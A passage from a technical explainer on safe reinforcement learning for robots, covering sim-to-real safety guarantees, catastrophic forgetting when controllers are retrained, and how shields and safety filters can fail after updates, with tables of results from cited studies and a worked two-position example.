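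The theorem doesn't give the value of δ, and a policy that is safe over such a wide range may not exist. Zubia and colleagues try to widen the safe range by disturbing the guide's actions during training, for example with random noise. They note that theory connects the amount of noise to δ only in special cases, so they measured the effect in simulation. A small robot had to avoid obstacles under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both between 0.5 and 1.5 times their training values. The table shows the average cost under the worst combination.

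| Course | Cost limit in training | Guide trained without noise | Best guide trained with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 5 | 805.1 | 2.3 |
| Five obstacles | 8 | 862.6 | 91.3 |
| Sixteen obstacles | 25 | 536.9 | 89.7 |

Disturbances greatly reduced the worst-case cost, but brought it within the limit only on the easiest course. More noise wasn't always better. A noise level of 0.29 gave a worst-case cost of 3.2 on the easiest course and 859.0 on the hardest. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained only one batch of guides, so the results can't show which noise level is best.

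*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a training stage between the simulator and the real world. Its robot navigates indoors using a camera. In the simulator, the robot learns one policy for reaching the goal and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the danger, and the backup policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The robot then continues training in more realistic surroundings, called the lab. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the simulator stage teaches the robot a range of "skills", each selected by a random number. The lab stage teaches it which skills to favour and certifies the resulting mixture.

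The certificate is a lower bound on expected performance and safety in environments that the robot has never seen. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, these bounds were between 70 and 90 per cent. A bound of 70 per cent allows the robot to fail in 30 out of 100 new environments. The certificate holds only if the lab environments are a fair sample of the places where the robot will work, so a robot certified on a sample of ordinary flats has no certificate for a warehouse. Zubia and colleagues instead assume a bounded range of dynamics. Because the certificate covers a random mixture of skills, an engineer who always uses the best skill is no longer running the certified controller. Hsu and colleagues tested the robot in ten real indoor spaces.

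*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch between the simulator and reality. This term is the simulator's average error in predicting the next state, multiplied by γL/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and L measures how sharply the expected cost changes between nearby states. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so even a small error at each step can allow the real cost to be much higher than the simulated cost.

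Nobody can measure the mismatch before the machine has run. As and colleagues estimate it by giving several copies of the simulator different physical settings and comparing their predictions. During training, they penalize the network wherever the copies disagree. Their theorem assumes that this penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term. If all the copies leave out the same effect, such as play in a worn joint, they may agree and still be wrong.

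As and colleagues compared SPiDR with domain randomisation, the common practice of training across many simulator settings without the extra cost. They ran five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Networks from both methods met the cost limit in simulation. The SPiDR networks also met it on both real machines, but those trained with domain randomisation exceeded it there by a wide margin. On the Go1, the SPiDR networks completed every trial without falling, whereas networks from an earlier robust training method, with its default settings, fell in about 88 per cent of trials. Five or ten trials can reveal a large excess in average cost but may miss a rare accident.

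SPiDR also stayed within the limit in Tangri and Calliess's benchmarks, but its penalty had to be tuned for each environment. An engineer can't tune the penalty for a new site without some information about how the machine behaves there.

Other methods use data to estimate the mismatch. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves that if the policy was safe across all the training conditions, its real cost is at most the limit plus an error that depends on the amount of real data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds, with a stated confidence, the gap between the model's prediction and the average next state for every state and command. Because this bound applies to the average, a single step may land further from the prediction.

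Dejavu needs no assumption about the simulator, because its test uses only recordings from the environment where the controller will work. A poor simulator may produce replacements that need more recordings to pass, or that never pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee does assume that the recorded runs are independent, that their starting states come from a fixed distribution, and that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Wear in a motor or a move to a new site would break these assumptions. Tangri and Calliess tested the method only in simulation, with a second simulator in place of the real machine.

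## How retraining removes safe behaviour

An owner may also retrain the controller because a motor has worn or the site has changed. Retraining on data from the new conditions can change what the network does in situations those data don't include. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new.

### The calculation for two positions

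The two-position machine starts with both weights at −0.5 and goes straight at A and B. Suppose its owner now wants it to turn right at B, where either action is safe, and retrains it with a reward for doing so. All the new data come from B, whose features are (1, 0).

The second feature is 0 at B, so only w1 can change d there. Suppose training raises w1 by 1.2, from −0.5 to 0.7.

| | w1 | w2 | d at B | Action at B | d at A | Action at A |
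|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | straight | −1 | straight |
| After retraining | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 | right | 0.2 | right, into the drop |

The controller now does what the owner wanted at B. But w1 is also part of the sum at A, so d rises by 1.2 there too, and the controller steers into the drop.

Training minimises a number called the loss, which here depends only on behaviour at B, so a mistake at A doesn't increase it. The weights w1 = 0.7 and w2 = −1.7 would work in both positions, giving 0.7 at B and −1 at A. Training only at B can't find them, because w2 has no effect there and so training doesn't change it. Training on records from both positions could find them.

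Larger networks have the same problem. A small training step in one state changes the output in another state in proportion to the overlap between the two. The overlap is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on the output in the first state times its effect in the second. For A and B this is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If A had features (0, 1), the overlap would be 0 and retraining at B would not change the output at A. In a network with thousands of weights, the overlap between two states is rarely exactly zero.

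### Forgetting in a simulated robot arm

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to do four jobs in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall and push an object around a wall. The network could already do the last two jobs, but it had to learn the first two before it could reach them.

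While the pretrained network practised the first tasks, it forgot the later ones. After 100,000 training steps, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall was zero, although it still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. When it reached the later tasks, it relearned them slowly and arrived at a different solution. Overall, it did no better than a network trained from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues found that larger networks forgot too.

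Relearning a lost skill mostly takes training time, but a network that has forgotten a hazard may have to relearn it through accidents. If a shield corrects the network's unsafe actions, the network may not relearn the hazard at all, because a naive training record gives a right turn at A that the shield corrected the same reward as going straight.

Rehearsal helped the robot arm most, enabling it to complete all four jobs in 80 per cent of attempts. Wołczyk and colleagues saved states from the original training, together with the old network's action probabilities, and penalised the new network for departing from those probabilities. Comparing the two networks only in the states the arm was currently visiting failed, because this held the new network to the old, useless behaviour on the first two jobs and provided no data from the last two. An owner therefore needs records from A to rehearse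 going straight there.

### What the shield hides

Suppose the retrained machine runs behind a working shield and spends one step in 1,000 at A. Over 100,000 steps, the shield corrects the new controller 100 times at A, whereas it never corrected the old one there. The machine doesn't fall with either controller, so the accident record doesn't show the change.

The overall intervention rate may not reveal much either. If a cautious shield already corrects 2 per cent of all steps, mostly without need, the 100 extra corrections at A raise the overall rate only to 2.1 per cent, even though the rate at A rises from 0 to 100 per cent. The overall rate can also rise because a new site has more hazards, even if retraining has removed no safe behaviour. To separate the two causes, an engineer has to compare what the old and new controllers propose in the same states.

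### Elastic weight consolidation

Rehearsal needs old data, which an owner may no longer have. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that stores only the old weights and an importance score for each. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value before retraining. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The importance F_i measures how strongly weight i affects the old network's choices. To estimate F_i for a controller, an engineer runs the old network on its old task, computes the derivative of each chosen action's log-probability with respect to weight i, and averages the squares of these derivatives. These averages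 are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights. A strong enough force can stretch any spring, so retraining can still move an important weight. In the two-position example, let the loss at B be ½(w1 − 0.7)², and let k = λ·F1 be the stiffness of the spring on w1. The total loss is smallest at w1 = (0.7 − 0.5k)/(1 + k).

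| Stiffness k | w1, and so d at B | d at A | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | right at both, falls at A |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.09 | right at both, falls at A |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.20 | right at B, straight at A |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.60 | straight at both, new task not learned |

The machine does the right thing in both positions only if the stiffness k is between 0.2 and 1.4. That range also depends on the new task. If the owner makes the loss at B ten times larger, the range becomes 2 to 14. A stiffness of 0.5, which was safe before, now gives w1 = 0.64, and the machine falls.

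The importance scores can also be misleading because each is an average over the old data, so a weight that matters only in a rare dangerous state gets a low score. EWC also penalises changes to each weight separately, whereas safety at A depends on the sum of w1 and w2. Lowering w2 would offset the increase in w1, but EWC penalises that change too.

EWC reduces the loss of skills. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, its total score without EWC stayed below 1, on a scale where 10 means at least human level in every game. With EWC, it learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on image tasks in a paper with the same title as Kirkpatrick's, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found much less forgetting than with plain training, although the network learned new tasks slightly less well.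 Wołczyk and colleagues found that EWC beat plain fine-tuning in all three of their test environments but did worse than the other methods they recommend.

### Less forgetting without more safety

None of those experiments measured safety. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured both safety and forgetting in three simulated environments.

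Two of the environments use running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The robots earn reward for running fast, but each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. The limits are about 3.2 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.6 for Ant. Every million steps, the researchers removed one or two legs or put them back. In the third environment, Safe Continual World, a robot arm turns off a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then does all three tasks again. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

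The comparison covered eight algorithms, with five random seeds each where they could run:

- PPO ignores the cost.
- CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID try to keep the average cost within a limit. The last two put a price on cost and adjust it according to how far the cost is above or below the limit.
- PPO+EWC adds the EWC penalty to PPO, and experience replay mixes old records equally with new ones.
- Safe EWC, one of the researchers' own two methods, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and adds the EWC penalty.
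- CF-EWC, their other method, lowers the importance of weights that contributed to costly actions, leaving them freer to change.

Forgetting here is the drop in reward between the end of one period on a task and the start of the next period on that task, divided by the reward gained while learning. Cost is the total accumulated during training in each period on a task.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
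|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | out of memory | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
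| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO, CPPO-PID and PPO+EWC all had a forgetting score of 0.242, but PPO's cost was almost 13 times that of CPPO-PID. On Ant, CF-EWC had very little forgetting but the highest cost. Adding EWC to PPO reduced forgetting on Ant but raised the cost by about a fifth.

This happens because the forgetting score measures only reward. A network that can still make a robot run fast can also make it break the speed limit. Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor runner usually stays within the limit, so forgetting can improve safety on these robots. A drop at A is a different kind of hazard, and the mug is a closer match.

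| Algorithm | Success rate with the arm | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Forgetting in this table refers to the success rate. Experience replay again ran out of memory. The costs varied greatly between runs and tasks, so small differences mean little.

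CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again on the second round. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the task changes. The second jump supports this, because CPO had already trained on the button task once.

Safe EWC had no such jump, but this is weak evidence that it retains safe behaviour better. It completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, and an arm that seldom reaches its goal is less likely to hit the mug. Its average cost over the whole button task was also higher than CPO's, at 42,172 compared with 8,388.

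Coursey and colleagues also tested Safe EWC with the cost penalty moved from the reward to the loss, and the HalfCheetah results matched those of PPO+EWC to the last reported digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there. A more likely explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change any training step.

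All the task changes were abrupt, and the algorithms knew when they happened. The costs were soft, so training could trade them against reward. None of the algorithms ran behind a shield, so the experiments show that networks forget, but not how often a shield would hide the forgetting.

### Adding safety to the new objective

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had more success with a real KUKA robot arm. They first trained a network in simulation, under widely varying physical conditions, to reach four targets without turning two joints past their limits. The network then continued to learn on the real arm, one target at a time, with only 100 episodes per target. They ran four versions of this second stage, with or without a safety objective and with or without EWC.

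Both versions without a safety objective learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit the joint limits. One of them had EWC, so keeping the weights near their old values didn't keep the arm safe. The version with a safety objective but no EWC learned quickly and stayed safe on its current target, but did much worse on the others. Only the version with both had a better combined score for reward and safety across all four targets than the network from simulation. It adapted more slowly, and the weights with high importance scores changed least.

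Josifovski and colleagues then used the combined method to teach the arm to grasp a small box. After the network was adapted to one box position, the real arm's success rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and the average collision cost fell from 0.1 to 0.0. They compared the result only with the unadapted network, so this test can't show how much EWC contributed.

Here the new training included the hazard, because it penalised the network for hitting a joint limit on the current target. Retraining the two-position machine only at B includes no such penalty for the hazard at A. The method also assumes that real conditions stay within the range covered in simulation, and it can't detect when they don't.

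### How far fine-tuning moves the network

How much a network forgets also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network to copy given answers. In their robot experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a large robot-control network, to pick up a can in simulation and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, the network kept more of its old skill after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

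The best predictor of forgetting was how much the network's output probabilities had changed on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 per cent in language models. In the image experiment, the change in the network's weights, scaled by Fisher importance, explained only 58 per cent. EWC penalises a similar quantity, which may help explain why it protects old behaviour imperfectly.

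Reinforcement learning has this advantage because it trains the network on its own actions, so it tends to strengthen existing behaviour. Supervised training on given answers can move the network much further from that behaviour. But when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct answers closest to the old network's outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How far the outputs move therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

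The two-position machine shows why a smaller change can help. Any w1 above 0 and up to 0.5 makes it turn right at B and still go straight at A, whereas 0.7 is too large. But reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily stop in that range, and the robots in experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues and by Coursey and colleagues lost behaviour they had learned earlier while training with it. The divergence is also an average over states in the new task, so a low value doesn't rule out a dangerous change in a state that never occurs in that task.

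Language models can lose safe behaviour in the same way. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on maths problems. They found that the models' safety scores fell further the more their outputs diverged from the original model's.

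## Why unsafe actions can still be executed with the shield on

The retrained two-position machine always proposes a right turn at A. A shield computed from a correct model blocks the turn whatever the network's weights are. But some shields also depend on recorded data or on a proof about one particular network, and an update can undermine either.

| How the shield decides | What safety depends on | What an update to the network can change |
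|---|---|---|
| Computes safe actions from a model | Correct model, sensors and timing | Whether the machine visits places where the model is wrong |
| Allows actions below a risk threshold | The above, and how many risks the controller takes | The accident rate |
| Learns from recorded runs | Similar situations in the records | How often the machine leaves those situations |
| Predicts what the network will do next | The learned model and the network | The verdict on the same action |
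| Stays off where a verifier approved the network | A proof about one set of weights | Whether the proof still applies |

### A proof about a simplified car

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, built a filter that keeps a car away from a stationary obstacle. Their model treats the car as a bicycle that goes exactly where its wheels point. Like the humanoid's filter, theirs uses a barrier function that must stay at or above 0:

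h = (σ·cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/R − 1/r

Here r is the distance to the obstacle's centre, R is the minimum distance and σ is a constant that the designer picks. The angle ξ is 0 when the car points directly away from the obstacle and 180 degrees when it points straight at it. Ferlez and colleagues used R = 4 metres and σ = 0.48. With these values, the car must stay at least 4 metres from the obstacle's centre when it points directly away and at least 7.7 metres when it points straight at it.

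At every moment, a range of steering angles keeps h from falling below 0. If the controller proposes an angle in this range, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with an angle from the range. An algorithm checks beforehand that the range is never empty. The proof then covers any controller whose output has no sudden jumps, so the filter doesn't have to change after an update.

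The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator whose car doesn't move exactly like the bicycle model. Ferlez and colleagues trained three networks under different conditions and ran each for 200 episodes with and without the filter. They then repeated the test with the obstacles shifted at random. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

| Training | Filter off | Filter on | Shifted obstacles, filter off | Shifted obstacles, filter on |
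|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Obstacles and filter | 44% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The filter prevented almost every collision, even for a network that had not encountered obstacles before, but that network still hit an obstacle in one episode out of 200 in each test. The network trained with the filter on had three collisions during training. The paper gives the length of training as 6,000 episodes in one place and 60,000 in another, so the collision rate was either 1 in 2,000 episodes or 1 in 20,000.

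None of these collisions could happen in the bicycle model. The car hits an obstacle at a distance of about 2.3 metres, so it must have come 1.7 metres closer than the proof allows. Ferlez and colleagues believe that the difference between the bicycle model and CARLA's car caused the collisions. This is plausible, but they do not present it as a tested explanation.

In the test closest to an update, two of the networks were retrained for 500 episodes on a new track. With the filter on, neither hit an obstacle. This agrees with the proof, but a few hundred episodes can't rule out a small collision rate. For example, a controller with a true collision rate of about 1.5 per cent could still complete 200 episodes without a collision.

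The filter also protects the car only from the hazard in its specification. By steering away from obstacles, it pushed the car towards the kerb. At the end of training, the car hit the kerb in 30 per cent of episodes with the filter, compared with 8 per cent when the network trained with obstacles but no filter.

### Delays and faulty readings

The bicycle model assumes that the steering angle can change instantly. If a car is heading straight for the obstacle at 40 kilometres an hour, a delay of about 0.15 seconds between measurement and steering could use up the whole 1.7-metre margin between 4 metres and a collision.

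Delay can also make the hot-water tank's shield fail. The shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres, but if the valve takes one second longer to close than the model assumes, 8 litres can flow in instead of 6, and the 100-litre tank overflows. An engineer who knows the longest possible delay can include it in the model. With one extra second of delay, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 91 litres to keep the same margin.

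A wrong sensor reading can have the same effect as a wrong model. Suppose the second sensor of the two-position machine fails and reports 0 at A. The features are then (1, 0), the same as at B, so the shield allows a right turn. With the original weights, d is −0.5, so the machine goes straight and the fault does no harm. After retraining raises w1 to 0.7, d is 0.7, so the machine turns right and falls.

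To prevent this, the shield has to forbid the right turn whenever the readings could have come from A. If the second sensor can fail unnoticed, the shield has to forbid the turn on every visit to B, and the machine can no longer do its new task. Ferlez and colleagues computed their car's readings from the simulator's record of its position, so their results give little information about sensor errors.

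### When an assumption fails completely

Much larger errors in the model can make a shield useless. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, using Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. Their shield assumed that each step underwater uses one unit of oxygen and that each upward move reduces the depth by 4. Under these assumptions, the submarine needs 23 steps to surface from the greatest depth, 92, so it can wait until about 23 units are left before heading up.

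After training, the researchers changed the game so that oxygen ran out twice as fast once the supply fell to 48 units. The same climb then needed 46 units, and a submarine that started it with 23 would run out halfway. The shield had kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every training episode, but it failed in every test episode. A cruder shield based only on the oxygen level, not the depth, succeeded in about 1 per cent of test episodes.

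A second experiment involved states where no action satisfies all the rules. A pump in a mine must run when the water is high but stay off when methane is present, to avoid an explosion. The shield's specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, one version of the shield let the network's own choice through. This version followed the rules in all training episodes but in none of the test episodes.

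Updating the network could expose this gap even if nothing in the mine changes. Suppose the old network always pumped early, so the water was never high when methane appeared. If the owner retrains the network to wait for cheaper electricity, the water will be high more often, and high water and methane may occur together for the first time.

Georgescu and colleagues' remedy is a shield that repairs itself while the machine is in use:

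1. A monitor compares what happens with the listed assumptions and pauses normal operation when one of them fails.
2. A learning program weakens the failed assumption until it fits what the monitor observed. In Seaquest, the new assumption is that a step uses one or two units of oxygen.
3. A second program checks whether the machine can still keep all the original rules. If it can't, the learning program weakens a rule too.
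4. The second program computes a new shield from the result.

In both experiments, controllers with this shield succeeded in every test episode. But in the mine, success meant following the repaired rules, which no longer require the pump to run when methane is present. The repair therefore prevents an explosion at the risk of flooding, so someone has to decide in advance which danger is worse.

The method needs a specification with a finite number of distinct conditions, such as "methane" or "no methane", and Georgescu and colleagues note that many continuous systems don't fit this form. The monitor can detect a failed assumption only if the specification lists that assumption and the sensors can observe the failure. The machine must also be able to pause safely during the repair, which is easier for a mine pump than for an aircraft. Their proof that the new shield can continue from the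 current state holds only under the new assumptions. If oxygen later fell by three units a step, the shield would need another repair.

### Risks that the shield permits

Some accidents happen even though the shield works as designed, because its designers accepted a small risk at each step. The strict shield in Könighofer and colleagues' snake game allowed any corridor with a collision risk of up to 1 per cent. If a controller enters five corridors per game at exactly that risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. If an update makes the controller enter 50 such corridors per game, the chance rises to 39 per cent with the same threshold.

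A shield can avoid this by limiting the total risk of a run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets a total allowance ε for the chance of failure and divides it among the steps, with ε_t for step t. The shield passes the network's action at step t only if a backup controller could then return the machine to a known safe region with probability at least 1 − ε_t. If a total of 1 per cent is split equally over 1,000 steps, each step gets 0.001 per cent.

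The proof covers any network, so an update can't raise the total risk above ε. But the engineer has to supply the backup controller and a region in which it keeps the machine safe, and the machine has to start in that region. The shield also uses a Gaussian process to learn how the machine responds to actions. This statistical model attaches an error estimate to each prediction, and if the estimates are too small, the true risk can exceed the allowance. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the allowances have to shrink towards zero, so the certainty required to allow an action has to keep rising.

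### Shields that learn from data

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021), the controller learns a model from experience that predicts its surroundings, including which states break the safety rule. Before each action, the shield uses this model to simulate several short futures. If too many contain a violation, the shield tries other actions until one passes.

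In one test, the controller had to reach targets on a grid without entering forbidden squares. The shield simulated 20 futures, each two steps long. Each test episode lasted 500 steps. The table gives the average number of violations per episode over five trained versions of each controller.

| Shield | Same grid every time | New grid each episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 33.7 |
| Learned model | 0.30 | 4.50 |
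| Actual game program | 0 | 0 |

The learned shield was associated with about 87 per cent fewer violations on both kinds of grid. A shield that looked ahead with the actual game program had none, so the remaining violations probably came from errors in the learned model or from dangerous futures that the learned shield didn't sample. The short look-ahead is also a weakness on machines that can't stop quickly. A shield that looks two steps ahead will detect a cliff too late for a car that needs six steps to brake.

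This shield also depends on the network, because it simulates futures in which the current network chooses the later actions. Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff and the old network would brake in the next step, so the simulated futures are safe and the shield lets the car continue. If an update makes the network accelerate instead, the shield may block the same action. Another update could instead make the shield allow actions it used to block. This dependence follows from the algorithm, although He and colleagues didn't test it separately. Goodall and Belardinelli's check avoids the problem by assuming that the backup controller takes over after the proposed action.

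*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes ADVICE, a shield that has no model of the future and instead compares each proposed action with recorded examples. The controller first trains for 1,000 episodes without protection. The system labels an action unsafe if it led directly to an accident, and safe if it completed the task or was the first action of an episode. It leaves out all other actions. A network then learns to place similar examples close together. When the controller proposes an action, the shield finds the five nearest examples and, at its default setting, allows the action if at least four of them are safe.

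In simulated tasks with wheeled robots, Bethell and colleagues report about 50 per cent fewer violations than the methods they compared theirs with. This reduction is useful when no model is supplied, but many violations remain.

An update can lead the machine into situations unlike any in ADVICE's records. ADVICE still classifies actions in those situations, because it always finds five nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Also, only the last action before a crash is labelled unsafe, so an action that makes a crash unavoidable three steps later doesn't get that label.

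Bethell and colleagues prove that the chance of misclassification falls as the safe and unsafe examples become better separated and the data more varied. They also moved a shield to a new task, where it reduced violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes. But they had trained the shield with obstacles in random positions and tested it with obstacles in fixed positions, which is easier than the reverse.

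After each episode, ADVICE also adjusts how many of the five neighbours must be safe. It compares the accident rate in the last 3 episodes with the rate in the last 25, and becomes stricter if the recent rate is more than one standard deviation higher. A bad update therefore has to cause at least one accident before the shield becomes stricter. After 24 episodes without an accident, a single accident is enough to trigger the change. If 2 of the last 25 episodes ended in accidents, the shield becomes stricter only if both were among the last 3.

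Learned shields also differ in what they do when they classify every action as unsafe. The shield by He and colleagues picks a random action, whereas ADVICE executes the network's original choice. With ADVICE, the updated network therefore has full control in these states.

### A robot that fell despite its safety mechanism

The way an engineer retrains the network can affect how often a shield fails. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned controllers for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to trot and to jump. If their safety mechanism predicts from the robot's state that the body will tilt too far, a separately trained recovery network takes over and returns the robot to standing.

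The experiment compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation, which freezes each layer's weight matrix W and adds a small correction BA. The adaptation had rank one, so B is a single column and A is a single row. A layer with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights therefore has only 512 numbers to train. The table gives the number of falls and other mechanical failures during fine-tuning, averaged over four runs.

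| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no safety mechanism | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with safety mechanism | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Low-rank adaptation with safety mechanism | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. It gives 27 failures, not 17.5, for jumping with full fine-tuning and the safety mechanism, and none in any run with low-rank adaptation. It doesn't specify whether the counts come from simulation or the real robot. By either count, full fine-tuning still caused many failures with the safety mechanism on.

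Nobody has proved that the shield works for every network. A retrained controller may move the robot so abruptly that the shield predicts a fall too late or the recovery network cannot prevent it. The measurements fit this explanation, because low-rank adaptation also reduced sudden changes in the commands. During fine-tuning for the jump, the average change between successive commands fell by 35.7 per cent with low-rank adaptation and by 5.7 per cent with full fine-tuning.

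Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that low-rank adaptation itself acts as a kind of safety filter. Their comparison supports combining it with a safety mechanism, but they didn't count failures for low-rank adaptation alone. They also started from a deliberately fragile controller, so a sturdier one might fail less often under either method. Training only a few values doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. In the two-position machine, changing w1 alone caused the fall.

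### Shields that are switched off where the network is safe

Checking every action can take a lot of computing time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that a full shield made an episode of a simple navigation task take 31 to 40 times as long to compute, yet changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. They therefore switched it off wherever they could prove that the network was safe without it.

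The method divides the possible inputs into regions and tests samples from each. A formal verifier then checks the regions that look safe. It either proves that the network chooses a safe action for every input in a region or finds an input for which the network doesn't. The method groups the remaining regions together and activates the shield only there. These groups can include some safe regions, which takes extra time but doesn't reduce safety.

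The check is worth making even for networks that seem reliable. Corsi and colleagues picked the five best of more than 250 trained networks. None of the five collided in 100 test runs, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. With the new method, the shield was active 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and computing an episode took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield.

On a second task, in which a robot navigates using only its own sensors, the shield was active between 1.3 and 61.7 per cent of the time, depending on the network. For this task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check and relied on the sampled tests, so the method's assurance is only probabilistic.

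Corsi and colleagues tested networks with fixed weights, but their method implies that an update invalidates the map of safe regions. With its original weights, the two-position machine goes straight at both A and B. A verifier would prove this, so the shield would be off in both positions. After retraining at B, the machine turns right at A and falls, because the shield is off there even though its rule for A is still correct.

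The owner therefore has to recompute the map for each new set of weights. In the first task, the formal check took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster. Until the new map is ready, the machine can run the new weights with the shield active everywhere, if its computer is fast enough to do a full check at every step. A computer chosen only for the part-time shield may be too slow, in which case the machine has to keep its old weights until the new map is finished.

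## How the installed program can differ from the trained network

A map of safe regions usually describes the network as a mathematical function with exact weights and arithmetic, but the machine runs a program built from that network. Engineers save the weights to a file, often round them to fewer bits, compile the result and run it on a particular processor. Each step can change the action the controller chooses, even without retraining.

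### Rounding the weights

Suppose the owner of the two-position machine retrains it more cautiously and ends up with w1 = 0.35 and w2 = −0.5. Then d is 0.35 at B and −0.15 at A, so the machine turns right at B and goes straight at A, as intended. Sensors are never exact, and on one visit to A they report (1.1, 0.9) instead of (1, 1). The controller still goes straight:

d = 0.35 · 1.1 − 0.5 · 0.9 = −0.065

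But the machine's computer can store weights only as multiples of 0.5. The second weight already fits, and the first becomes 0.5. The program therefore computes

d = 0.5 · 1.1 − 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.10

and turns right, into the drop. A test with the ideal readings (1, 1) wouldn't reveal the fault, because d is then exactly 0 and the machine turns only if d is above 0.

The same conversion did not harm the original controller. Both of its weights were −0.5, so rounding left them unchanged and d was −1 at this reading. The update kept the right action at A but left a much smaller margin, which rounding then eliminated.

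| Weights stored in multiples of | w1 in the program | d at (1.1, 0.9) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rounding | 0.35 | −0.065 | straight |
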